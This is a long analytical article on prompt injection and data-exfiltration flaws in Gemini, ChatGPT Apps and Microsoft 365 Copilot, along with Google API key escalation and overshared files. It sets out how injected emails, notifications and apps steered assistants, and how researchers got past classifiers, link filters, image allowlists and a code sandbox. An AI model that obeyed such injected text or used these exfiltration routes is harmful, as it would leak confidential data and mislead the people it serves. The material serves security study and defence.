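After Google fixed the calendar flaws, Yair looked for another way in and found one in notifications. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications from messaging apps and reply to them. This feature made every app that can notify the user an entry point, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and text messaging, because Google doesn't control who writes the messages.

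Because of Google's earlier work, the old method of delaying an action until the user's next reply failed in every attempt. From Gemini's behavior, Yair inferred that a new check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last message to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission for the action. The check was reliable only if the user had taken in everything in that message. In a spoken conversation users can miss part of a message, and Yair used this to obtain permission that the user didn't know they had given.

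The permission gave access to almost everything reached in the calendar study, including household devices and video calls. It also gave access to two features that study hadn't reached, Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled tasks.

Some of the possible harm involved no other product. A planted notification could make Gemini announce a false message attributed to one of the user's real contacts. For example, a driver might hear that their manager wants some documents uploaded to a shared folder (The Hacker News, 2026). Requiring the assistant to ask for confirmation before sensitive operations wouldn't prevent this, because the driver would upload the documents themselves.

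Google confirmed in November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had dealt with the attacks. The fix runs on Google's servers, so users didn't have to install anything. People who don't want Gemini to read their notifications can also turn the feature off. The classifier improvements are the only change SafeBreach reports. The classifier is meant to recognise malicious text before it can do harm, but it doesn't check whether a user understood what they were agreeing to.

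Yair's result is also a reason to doubt the lower risk ratings in the calendar study, which he co-wrote. That study assumed that an attacker facing good defences would need special equipment and several months. Yair found his new method by trial and error, without access to Gemini's internal workings, and reported it less than two months after Google had described its repairs. Google's defences weren't the five in the study, so he didn't prove the estimate wrong. But a rating of "unlikely" would have been too optimistic for the repaired Gemini.

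Google describes its defence of Workspace as a continuous process in which its own teams simulate attacks and outside programmes help discover new ones. This is a reasonable way to manage a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. It also means that a fix announced after a disclosure covers the attack methods known at the time.

### Third-party apps in one chat

In the Gemini cases, the stranger sent something to a product the user already had. If an assistant accepts apps from other developers, an attacker could also get in through a hostile app.

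OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps in October 2025. The apps work inside a conversation, where a person might use one to find a flight and another to add the departure to a calendar. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, counted 122 apps in OpenAI's catalogue in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026, with 369 added in March. Once a user has connected an app, ChatGPT can use it in any conversation where it seems relevant, even if the user doesn't name it.

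All the apps in a conversation share one context, and every app can add text to it, if only by returning a result. The model uses this text when choosing what request to send to the next app. One app cannot operate another, but the model can operate any of them, so a hostile app can try to get the model to operate another app on its behalf, which is known as a confused deputy attack. The hostile app's text stays in the conversation and can take effect several requests later.

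Wang and colleagues at Ohio State University and the University of Wisconsin tested whether one app could steer ChatGPT's use of another. They built a hostile guide to tourist attractions and an honest hotel finder, which they used only in their own accounts and never published. In one test, the guide made ChatGPT search the wrong city when the user later asked for hotels. In another, it made ChatGPT use the hotel app when the user hadn't asked for hotels. Both attacks worked on all six models the researchers tried, although one model needed different wording.

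The paper records whether each attack worked but gives no attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed). Its results therefore show that none of the six models was immune, but not how reliable the attack was or whether newer models resisted it better than older ones.

The honest app did nothing wrong in either test, since it only answered a properly formed request. A user who saw hotels in the wrong city would probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT had made an ordinary mistake. The hotel app's developer couldn't have prevented this with better code, because the false information came in through somebody else's product.

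#### The comparison with operating systems

Operating systems also run programs from developers who may not trust one another. Android gives each app a separate identity and checks permissions before one app can get data from another. Apple confines each app to a sandbox, where it can reach only what the system allows. These systems can identify which program is making a request. In contrast, ChatGPT's context is a single sequence of text, and the system has no record of where each piece came from that it can use to control access.

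MS-DOS and the early Macintosh ran other companies' programs for years without protecting one program's memory from another. They are counterexamples to Wang and colleagues' claim that every mature platform of this kind built such barriers before it admitted outside developers. A platform can therefore add isolation later, although its developers and users may already rely on its absence by then.

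When two programs exchange a message, an operating system can check who sent it, who should receive it and whether the sender has permission, without acting on the content. A language model must read a message to judge whether it is safe, and the message can influence the model as it reads. The safety check therefore has the same weakness as the assistant it is supposed to protect.

The researchers sketch a better design in which each app works in its own small context. ChatGPT would give the app a summary of the relevant part of the user's request and check whatever the app returned before adding it to the main conversation. This would prevent an app from writing directly into the context that other apps depend on.

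This would be a large improvement, but it couldn't offer the kind of guarantee an operating system does. A hotel app might return a list of hotels with a remark about where the user prefers to stay. The remark could be helpful, or it could be an attempt to influence the next search. No fixed rule can reliably distinguish the two, so the check would depend on a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong.

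Reviewing apps one at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't cover combinations of apps, and 888 apps can form 393,828 pairs. Review also happens before publication, but some of the text an app puts into a conversation comes from its developer's servers and can change afterwards.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its reward programme, which classed prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The researchers found the weakness still present in May, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has changed the design since. They could examine only the part of ChatGPT that runs on the user's device, so OpenAI's servers may have had protections they couldn't see. If so, these didn't stop the tests from succeeding.

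### What sharing is worth

Shared context is also a large part of what makes these assistants useful. Someone can ask ChatGPT to compare a hotel app's prices with the offers in a rewards app, which neither app could do alone. An employee can ask Gemini Enterprise about a budget without remembering whether the figures are in an email or a document. If the products shared no context, people would have to go back to copying information between them.

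This is a strong argument against complete separation, but it doesn't justify every connection. Much of the benefit comes from passing facts between products, while the most serious scenarios depend on letting outside text choose an action. For example, a flight app needs to give the calendar a date and time, but it doesn't need to influence which hotel the user books. A calendar has to show meeting titles, but the model doesn't need them to operate a boiler.

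Facts and instructions overlap. In the hotel test, a false destination caused the damage, and a destination is a fact that a travel assistant should carry from one app to the next. A rule that outside text may supply facts but never instructions would stop calendar text from opening windows, but a false fact could still send someone to the wrong city.

Limits on sharing may be less disruptive than developers fear. Wang and colleagues examined one of the features that apps use to put text into a conversation, and argue that removing it would break a substantial fraction of existing apps. However, they counted 75 of the 888 apps using it, or about 8%. Their better argument against removing it is that apps would still have to return results, which enter the same context.

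### Demonstrations and real attacks

All the attacks described here were demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts, Tenable used mock victims, and Noma showed its method in a proof-of-concept video. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the notification method in a real attack. Accounts of the other flaws don't describe real victims either.

The risk ratings should not be treated as a measure of how many people have been harmed. Nassi and colleagues note that such attacks are rare in the wild, which is one reason companies tend to consider the danger low. Several of the disclosures also come from companies that sell security products and have a commercial interest in alarming findings. Google's confirmation of GeminiJack and its fixes after each of the other reports are therefore important evidence that the flaws were real.

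The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody tried these attacks than it would be if they were easy to notice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, GeminiJack set off no security controls, and the employee received a normal answer. In the ChatGPT tests, the result looked like an ordinary error. Companies that operate assistants could search their own records for signs of such attacks, but outsiders can't. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible in products people were using, but not how often anyone carried them out.

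### Text that outlasts the conversation

Starting a new conversation gives the model a fresh context, but a stranger's text may remain elsewhere, most simply in an ordinary document. In the GeminiJack scenario, a shared document had no effect until an employee's search retrieved it. It could affect any employee who asked about the right subject, and the person who planted it didn't need to know who would ask or when.

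Injected text can also persist in the notes that an assistant saves for later conversations. On their project's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair credit the security researcher Johann Rehberger with demonstrating this for Gemini. They included long-term memory among their five classes because of his work.

The calendar method couldn't change Gemini's memory or schedule tasks, and SafeBreach suspects that Google guarded those features more strictly. Yair's notification method could do both, and in his demonstrations Gemini saved a false name for the user and set up a daily task to read out recent messages. Here too, it was wrong to assume that the user had understood what they agreed to.

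A false name does little harm, but Gemini's memory is tied to the account rather than the phone, so a false memory planted through a notification could influence Gemini on the same person's computer or smart speaker. A classifier that blocks new injections doesn't remove false memories Gemini has already saved, so someone has to find and delete them.

Wang and colleagues raise the same possibility for ChatGPT but didn't test it. If the model mistook an app's text for something the user wanted it to remember, the effect could last after the user disconnected the app. Whether this can happen depends on how OpenAI's servers decide what to save, which the researchers couldn't observe. They suggest that future work consider basing that decision on where text came from, so that text from an app wouldn't count as a statement by the user.

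Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would stop Gemini from updating its saved information after using a tool that brings in outside data. Software could enforce this without judging what any text means. The rule would also block some reasonable requests, such as asking the assistant to read a hotel's confirmation email and remember the check-in time.

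## Permissions and credentials that gain new power when AI is added

A stranger's text can make an assistant do only what the assistant has permission to do. Companies set up many of those permissions long before they had an assistant, for people and programs that used them in limited ways. After a company adds a model, an unchanged permission can allow something its creator never considered.

### Whose rights the assistant uses

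Giving an assistant the user's full rights is convenient because the employer already records who may see what. But people use only a small part of their access. A finance manager might have access to 40,000 documents and open 30 of them in a week. The rest are fairly safe as long as the manager decides what to open, but much less safe if an assistant can open them and a stranger's text can influence which ones it chooses.

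Other assistants sign in with the software's own account. An administrator can give this account less access than any employee has. However, the account can reach the same files whoever is asking, so the software must check what each person may see. Without that check, an intern could get an answer drawn from the directors' files, and the assistant would be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

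A developer can also limit the assistant's permissions to what one task needs. For the request "prepare me for tomorrow's meeting", the software might give it ten minutes of read access to one calendar event, the guests' emails and two files. A hostile invitation could then expose only those items.

Google's API keys fitted none of these arrangements, because they didn't identify a user or a service account.

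### How a map key became a Gemini key

An API lets one program use another program's service, and an API key is a string of characters that the first program sends with its requests. A website that shows a Google map has to send its key from the visitor's browser, so any visitor can find the key. Google considered this harmless because it used the key only to identify which customer's project to bill. Google told developers to paste Maps keys into their web pages, and it described API keys as not secret in its security checklist for Firebase, a set of services for app developers.

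In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Gemini accepted the same keys. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials.

Google Cloud customers group their services, keys and bills into projects. What a key could do depended on the services its owner allowed it to use and the services somebody had enabled in its project:

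usable(key) = allowed(key) ∩ enabled(project)

The symbol ∩ means the services that appear on both lists. New keys were unrestricted by default, which meant that their allowed list included every service. For an unrestricted key, the formula reduces to:

usable(key) = enabled(project)

Such a key therefore gained access to another service whenever anyone enabled one. In Leon's example, a developer publishes a Maps key on a public page, and three years later a colleague enables Gemini in the same project to build a prototype. The published key then also works for Gemini. Google gave no warning, asked for no confirmation and sent no email. A key restricted to Maps would not have gained access to Gemini.

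The design relied on keys that were safe to publish staying safe. That required every service in the project to remain harmless if strangers had access to it, and Gemini wasn't, because developers store private material with it.

### The scale and the damage

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a roughly 700-tebibyte archive of public web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public web page, which used no AI, since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

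The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, because Common Crawl covers only part of the web and leaves out phone apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that Quokka, a mobile security company, separately scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, or nearly 99,000. Many apps must have shared keys, because the scan found only a little over 35,000 different ones. These were Google keys of every kind, and a key could reach Gemini only if its project had Gemini enabled and its restrictions allowed it.

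According to Leon, someone with a working key could access files and datasets that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini. They could also access cached content, such as a long document that a developer stores for the model to use in several requests. They could even use up the project's quota, which would stop the owner's own AI features from working.

The scan doesn't show how much private data was at risk or whether anyone took it. Willison (2026) notes that Truffle Security verified the keys by requesting Gemini's list of available models. A successful reply proved that Gemini accepted the key, but some of the projects may have had no private data stored there.

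There is more evidence of financial harm, though it comes from developers' own accounts. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) collects several. A developer on Reddit described $82,000 in charges within 48 hours after a key was stolen, and a small business owner in Canada reported a bill of $10,000. Another developer put the cost of an attack at $1 million. None of these figures has been independently confirmed, but they aren't implausible, since Leon estimates that heavy use of a single account could cost thousands of dollars a day.

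Google introduced spending caps for individual projects in March 2026, according to its release notes. A cap limits the bill from a stolen key, but it doesn't protect the data.

### Privilege escalation or a customer's mistake

A misconfiguration is usually a mistake by the person who set a system up, while privilege escalation means that someone obtains rights they weren't supposed to have. Leon chose "privilege escalation" because of the order of events. The developer published a harmless key, as Google had instructed. Somebody else then enabled Gemini, which didn't go against Google's instructions either. The key now had to be kept secret, but its owner wasn't told.

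He blames two decisions by Google. It used one type of key both for public identification and for access to private data, when separate publishable and secret keys would have been safer. It also made new keys unrestricted by default.

Google could reply that customers had always been able to restrict their keys, and that its page for creating a key warned about unauthorised use. This is a reasonable point about keys that people created after enabling Gemini, but much weaker for older keys. A developer who left a Maps key unrestricted in 2022 risked strangers running up charges, but couldn't have considered the risk to files stored in a product that didn't exist yet.

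Google had also exposed keys of its own, which is further evidence that customers were not simply careless. Google first classified the reported behaviour as intended, but by January 2026 it had reclassified it as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation". The "single service" is presumably Gemini, where the keys gained extra access, but the flaw needed at least two services, one that required a public key and one that accepted the same key as permission to read private data.

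### The repair

Google repaired the flaw in stages:

1. In December 2025 it began blocking exposed keys from Gemini, and Truffle Security gave it the full list of 2,863. This protected the owners of keys that somebody had found, but left the design unchanged.
2. On May 7, 2026, it started to block unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time. Around then it also began requiring at least one service restriction on new keys created in the Cloud Console, the main control panel for Google Cloud.
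3. From May 28, every new key from AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, was an authorization key, a new type made for Gemini. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records this date.
4. On June 19, Gemini stopped accepting all unrestricted keys, as Google announced on its developer forum.

Google now calls the old type a standard key. It identifies the project to bill but not the caller. An authorization key belongs to a service account, an identity that a customer creates for a program, and Gemini handles each request with that account's rights. By default the key works only for Gemini. Google also promises to disable authorization keys quickly if it detects a leak.

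Google planned one more stage, starting in September 2026, in which Gemini would reject all standard keys. The table shows what each stage meant for a key in a project with Gemini enabled.

| Type of key | Before the repair | Since June 19, 2026 | Under the September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unrestricted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Standard, allowed to use only Maps | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
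| Standard, allowed to use Gemini | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Authorization key | Did not exist | Accepted | Accepted |

The September cut-off probably didn't take place on schedule. Google's documentation still announced it in mid-September, but Google had removed the notice by September 26, according to Tech Dev Notes, which records no reason. Google's release notes up to October 13 don't mention a cut-off, but this is weak evidence because they don't mention the June change either. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide based on Google's documentation and updated on November 29, mentions the rejection of unrestricted keys but no wider ban. Google may have postponed or dropped the last stage, perhaps because too many customers still depended on standard keys.

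The June change matters more for the original flaw, because enabling Gemini no longer gives new power to an old unrestricted key. The remaining danger is a public key whose owner has explicitly allowed it to use Gemini. Abbi Labs says this can happen when a developer asks an AI coding tool to add an AI feature. The tool finds the Firebase key already in the app, reuses it and adds Gemini to the key's allowed services. Google's Firebase documentation warns against this, so "misconfiguration" is a fair description here.

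Old keys can also be hard to find. Google emailed the owners of affected projects before the June deadline. In a forum post, *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a customer describes searching all of their organisation's projects without finding the key the email referred to. In the passage they quote, Google says only that the project contains at least one unrestricted key.

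Authorization keys still need protection, because anyone who copies one can act as the service account. Google tells developers to treat them like passwords and keep them out of web pages and apps. Google also says that requests made with these keys don't appear in Google Cloud's usage figures for service accounts, so a customer who suspects a leak has to check other sources, such as billing records and the API's own usage data.

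### Files that were hard to find

Old permissions on office files can also become more dangerous, although here the assistant gives nobody a new right. Suppose an employee in a company of 5,000 people wants to share a salary spreadsheet with eight colleagues but chooses a setting that opens it to the whole company. For years nobody else reads it, because nobody else knows it exists. The mistake does no harm until an assistant can search every file that each employee is allowed to open.

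Employees could already have found the salary spreadsheet through ordinary search, but they would have had to look for it, probably with the right words. An assistant's retrieval step can match a question to a file by meaning and bring up the file for someone who wasn't looking for it. An employee who asks whether their team's pay is competitive might get an answer based on their colleagues' salaries.

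Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot respects existing permissions, so it shows people only what they already have the right to view. Without this protection, the assistant could also reveal files that are correctly restricted. But the protection depends on the permissions being correct. In the example, Copilot would be working as designed when it used the spreadsheet, because the company's permission settings allow every employee to read it.

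Oversharing also makes prompt injection more dangerous. If only eight people can open the spreadsheet, an attacker's text has to reach the assistant of one of those eight. Once the whole company can open it, the text can reach the spreadsheet through any of 5,000 assistants. The attack still has to work and the data still needs a way out, so theft doesn't become 625 times as likely. But the eight people who need the file can no longer protect it by being careful.

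The harm caused by overshared files is difficult to measure. Counting every file that all employees can open would give too high a number, because some files, such as the travel policy, are meant for everyone. A better measure would be the number of the AI assistant's answers that used a file the user wasn't meant to see. To calculate it, a company would need the assistant's logs and someone who knew what the permissions should have been.

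The direct remedy is to correct the permissions, which protects the files from people as well as assistants. In a large company this can mean reviewing many years of sharing decisions, often after the people who made them have left. In the meantime, administrators can exclude some folders from retrieval, but this makes the assistant less useful and leaves the files open to anyone who finds them another way.

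### Narrowing rights to one task

Even correct permissions give an assistant much more access than most tasks need. Restricting a credential to one service, as Google does with authorization keys, helps if somebody steals the key, but it doesn't separate the tasks a company uses that service for.

Narrower rights are easiest to arrange for routine work. An assistant that fills in expense claims needs only a folder of receipts and a form, so a developer can limit its access to those. Because the developer sets this limit before the model reads anything, text on a receipt can't extend it. David C's rule instead reduces the assistant's rights after outside text has arrived.

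Open-ended requests are harder, because the assistant often finds out what it needs while it works. In the meeting example, it reads in the invitation that the guests will discuss the budget. If the software then grants access to the budget automatically, the outsider who wrote the invitation has helped decide what the assistant may open. If the software refuses access, the briefing leaves out the most important document. The software could ask the user for approval, but Yair's notification attack worked by getting permission from users who didn't know what they were agreeing to. Frequent requests would probably make people less careful about what they approve.

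Developers can also keep credentials away from the model. In September 2026, Google documented a way to do this for agents that run on its servers, according to Tech Dev Notes. The agent works in a sandbox that doesn't contain the passwords or keys, and a separate program adds them to its outgoing requests. A stranger's text then can't make the agent reveal a key. But the text could still make the agent send a harmful request, and the separate program would add the key to that request too, unless another rule blocked it.

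## Data leaving through another trusted product

If an assistant opens a confidential budget on a stranger's instructions, the budget leaks only if the data then leaves through an exit channel. Blocking these channels is an attractive defence because it can work even when the model follows the injected instructions. It is harder inside a product family, because safeguards that block unknown sites usually allow the company's own services, and some of those services will contact an outside site at anyone's request.

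### How an allowlist can let in the whole web

A web page can send data out just by showing an image. The browser requests the image from the server at its address without asking the user. The request includes the full address, so the server's owner can read any text in that address, even if no such image exists. If an assistant's answer contains an image address that includes a line from a budget, displaying the answer can send that line to the server's owner.

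A website can defend against this by sending the browser a content security policy, a set of rules about what a page may load and from where. The rule for images is normally an allowlist, a list of permitted sites, and the browser refuses to load images from any other site, whatever the model writes.

The allowlist can fail because of server-side fetches, in which a company's server retrieves an outside page or file itself instead of leaving this to the user's browser. A chat service may do this to show a preview of a link, and an image search may do it to analyse a picture. If a service on the allowlist fetches any address it receives, the browser sees only a permitted request to that service and can't control which site the service contacts next. The sites a page can reach are therefore:

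reach(page) = A ∪ F(A)

A is the allowlist, F(A) is every site that services on the list will fetch on request, and ∪ means the sites in either group. If even one service on the list will fetch any public address, F(A) is the whole public web, however short the list is.

A security review of the preview service alone could easily miss the problem. In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to send a request it shouldn't. Engineers usually worry that the request will reach private machines inside the company's network, so a common protection is to refuse internal addresses and allow public ones. A preview service with this protection would pass the usual test, but a data thief wants it to contact a public address, which it normally does.

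The image allowlist for Microsoft 365 Copilot's page had 29 different entries in 2025, based on the copy printed in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Nearly all were Microsoft's own sites, including Teams, SharePoint and Bing. Each entry allowed every feature of a site, so a single feature that fetches outside addresses is enough to get around the allowlist.

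### EchoLeak and a Teams service

EchoLeak began with an email from a stranger. Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, so a later question on a related subject could bring the email into the context. Its instructions told the model to put sensitive data from the context into a web address. The researchers, then at Aim Security, had to get past three safeguards, each of which relied on a false assumption:

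1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It relied on instructions for an assistant looking different from instructions for a person, but ordinary emails are full of requests, and the researchers' email passed as one.
2. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers. The filter recognised only some of the ways to write them.
3. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites. It relied on a request to a Microsoft site going no further, but a Teams service passed the request on to an outside server.

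None of these weaknesses was enough to leak the data alone. An email that fooled the classifier would have achieved little if Copilot had removed every outside address from its answer. The gap in the link filter was harmless until somebody could influence what Copilot wrote, and the Teams service could not leak the budget alone because it had no access to it. The first two together could leak data if the employee clicked a link. The third made the click unnecessary because the browser loaded the image automatically.

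Ravia describes a service in SharePoint similar to the one in Teams, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers preferred the Teams service because it required nothing from the victim. Removing Teams from the allowlist would therefore have made the attack harder, but data could still have left through SharePoint.

The employee had little chance of noticing. Copilot normally shows which documents it used, but the email could include an instruction not to mention it. According to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the leak would have looked like a broken link or image. As far as Ravia knows, employers couldn't have stopped the attack with any administrator setting either.

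### SearchLeak and Bing

A year later, the data security company Varonis found a way to get data out through Bing. In the attack, called SearchLeak, the attacker sends the victim a link that opens Copilot's search page for businesses with a query already filled in. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious addresses are unlikely to block it. One click makes Copilot run the query with the victim's access to mail, meetings and files.

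This attack also depended on three weaknesses. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated the query in the link as instructions to follow, rather than just a description of what to look for. Second, Copilot turned any page code in its answers into harmless plain text only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Finally, the allowlist included Bing, whose image-search feature fetches a picture from whatever address it receives.

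Again, the attack depended on all three weaknesses. Without the first, the attacker couldn't have put an image into the answer. If the protection had worked in time, the image would have been plain text, and if Bing hadn't fetched outside addresses, the browser would have blocked the request. Varonis notes that engineers have known about the second and third kinds of flaw for years. The new part was the AI, which gave an outsider a way to use them.

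In SearchLeak, the stranger's text reached Copilot as the user's own request, whereas in EchoLeak it came in an email that Copilot had retrieved. Even a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved content could have followed the SearchLeak text, because it appeared to come from the user.

Bing was on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft may have had good reasons to keep it there, since a page that shows search results needs to load images from Bing. But after EchoLeak, a check of every allowlisted site for features that fetch outside addresses would have included Bing. Varonis now recommends this check.

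### Three more exits in ReLeak

Aim's researchers now work as Cato AI Labs at Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. On December 3, 2026, they disclosed three more ways to take data out of Copilot, grouped under one name in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three are zero-click and start as EchoLeak does, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question.

The data's first route out was again through Bing. Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's servers forwarded the request to the outsider. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this route to SearchLeak's, except that SearchLeak required a click.

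The second used files that Copilot created, such as Word documents and PDFs. Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data in it to OneDrive or SharePoint, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file. The design relied on a saved file doing nothing until a person opened it.

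Data left through the third exit without passing through another product. Copilot can write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network connection. Cato's researchers got one of these programs to send data directly to an outside server. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) calls this the most embarrassing of the three for Microsoft, whose documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

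Each route combined a failure to stop the injected instructions with a failure to block a way out for the data. Microsoft's classifier missed the emails because their instructions looked like legitimate requests, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. If the data had had no way out, the emails could still have distorted Copilot's answers, but nothing would have leaked. Bing and the background processing would have had no private data to forward without the emails, and an outsider could not have got code into the sandbox.

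ReLeak also shows the limits of fixing the allowlist. A stricter list could have closed the Bing exit, because the first request came from the user's browser, but not the other two exits, where the requests came from Microsoft's servers. A content security policy has no effect on a server that processes files or runs code, so each server needs its own limits on what it can contact.

Antipov adds that agents built with two other Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can use the same code feature. Nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

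### The severity scores

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which flaws to deal with first. It turns a few judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The table lists the published scores for each exit.

| Disclosure | What the victim did | What contacted the outside server | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | A Teams service | 9.3 |
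| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Bing | 6.5 (some reports also give 7.5) |
| ReLeak, images | Asked Copilot a question | Bing | Not public |
| ReLeak, files | Asked Copilot a question | Background processing of saved files | Not public |
| ReLeak, code | Asked Copilot a question | A program in Copilot's sandbox | 8.6 (originally 7.4) |

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws, gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that Microsoft took the victim's click into account, while the database assessed the flaw as requiring no user action.

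The formula supports this explanation. Consider a flaw that exposes confidential data but changes nothing, and that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account or special conditions. Its score is:

6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u, rounded up to one decimal place

The first term measures the harm, and the second measures how easy the attack is. In the second term, u is 0.62 if the victim has to do something, such as click, and 0.85 if not. The score is 6.43 with a click and 7.48 without one, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5. SearchLeak needed a click, so 6.5 fits the rules better.

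The two records may no longer differ. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that both Microsoft's record and the database entry show 6.5. The database's maintainers may have corrected its score, or reporters may have read different parts of the entry. TechRadar reports a third figure, "10/10 critical", probably because it confused the highest label on Microsoft's scale with the highest CVSS score.

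CVSS also has a setting called scope, for flaws that do harm beyond the authority of the component that contains them. SearchLeak's two reported scores fit the formula with scope off, although the data came from a mailbox and left through Bing. An assessor could defend this choice by treating Microsoft's cloud as one system. With scope on, the flaw would score 7.4 if the victim had to click and 8.6 if not. The score for ReLeak's code flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6, so Microsoft may have first assumed that the victim had to do something and then corrected this. However, other combinations of settings also give 7.4.

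None of these scores measures how likely an attack is or how much data a particular company could lose. The amount a company could lose depends mostly on what data its employees' assistants can access.

### What is known about real attacks

No public evidence shows that criminals used any of these methods. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed EchoLeak before it affected customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). According to The Next Web, Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak when it published its findings.

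Microsoft's statements are stronger evidence than Cato's, because Microsoft can search the records of the services that forwarded the data. But Microsoft didn't explain in its EchoLeak statement how it checked, and it has an interest in reassuring customers.

### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft repaired all the flaws on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. EchoLeak took more than one attempt because Microsoft found further problems after its first fix. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove embedded images and some kinds of links from outside content, and say Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain situations. Those options address the cause more directly, since an email that never enters the context can't steer the model, but they also make Copilot less useful to people who work with customers or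 suppliers.

Less is publicly known about how SearchLeak was repaired. Microsoft's advisory classified the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in a command, according to The Next Web. This category fits older attacks such as SQL injection better than it fits prompt injection, which David C believes has no equivalent fix.

The SearchLeak repair evidently didn't block every way of sending data out through Bing. Cato reported its findings between late July and August, after Varonis had published SearchLeak, and Microsoft fixed the new Bing route in November. In June, Microsoft may have fixed only the link or the timing problem, or blocked one way of using Bing and missed another. Either repair would have stopped SearchLeak, which needed all three weaknesses, but whatever was left unfixed could still be used in a different attack.

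Microsoft made three separate repairs for ReLeak, starting with the code sandbox. Microsoft says in its advisory that customers don't need to do anything, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

Microsoft described its approach most clearly in public after EchoLeak, when it told Fortune that it was adding "defense-in-depth measures", meaning several layers of protection that an attack has to get past. This is standard practice, and it worked to some extent, because the researchers had to find a gap in every layer. For EchoLeak, they spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak critical, although its score would have justified a milder label.

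However, the layers protect less than their number suggests. Suppose a classifier, a link filter and an allowlist each stop 90% of attacks. If they failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. But the link filter and the allowlist follow fixed rules, so an attacker who finds a gap in either can use it every time until the company closes it. An attacker who knows a gap in both has to beat only the classifier, and would succeed once in ten attempts.

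Such gaps are also becoming easier to find. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

### Whether it is the same mistake each time

The researchers believe one design error causes all these flaws. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that agents are vulnerable because they use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He wants either additional controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. Faisal reports that Gruss's former colleagues wrote after ReLeak that "too little progress has been made".

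This is right about EchoLeak and ReLeak, where an outsider's email shared a context with confidential files. It fits SearchLeak less well, because the outsider's text took the place of the user's request. Every current assistant that reads outside text has the same weakness, not just Microsoft's. Microsoft could remove outside mail from the context, but many customers bought Copilot partly to deal with that mail.

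Whether Bing or a file processor will contact any address it receives depends on ordinary software, which engineers can check and change. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak route all relied on the same design error, in which Microsoft's allowlist permitted a site without accounting for a feature that forwarded requests elsewhere. Microsoft could have looked for this error after the first case. The other two ReLeak routes had different causes, but they also depended on a wrong belief about which parts of the system could contact the outside world.

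The number of disclosures is weaker evidence than the repeated appearance of Bing. Researchers have looked harder at Copilot since EchoLeak made it a well-known target, and companies such as Cato and Varonis sell protection against the flaws they publicise. Copilot has also gained features, including some that ReLeak used to send data out, so more flaws don't necessarily mean that the older defences got worse. EchoLeak became public a year before SearchLeak, although The Next Web counts both among three disclosures in six months. The other is Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot.

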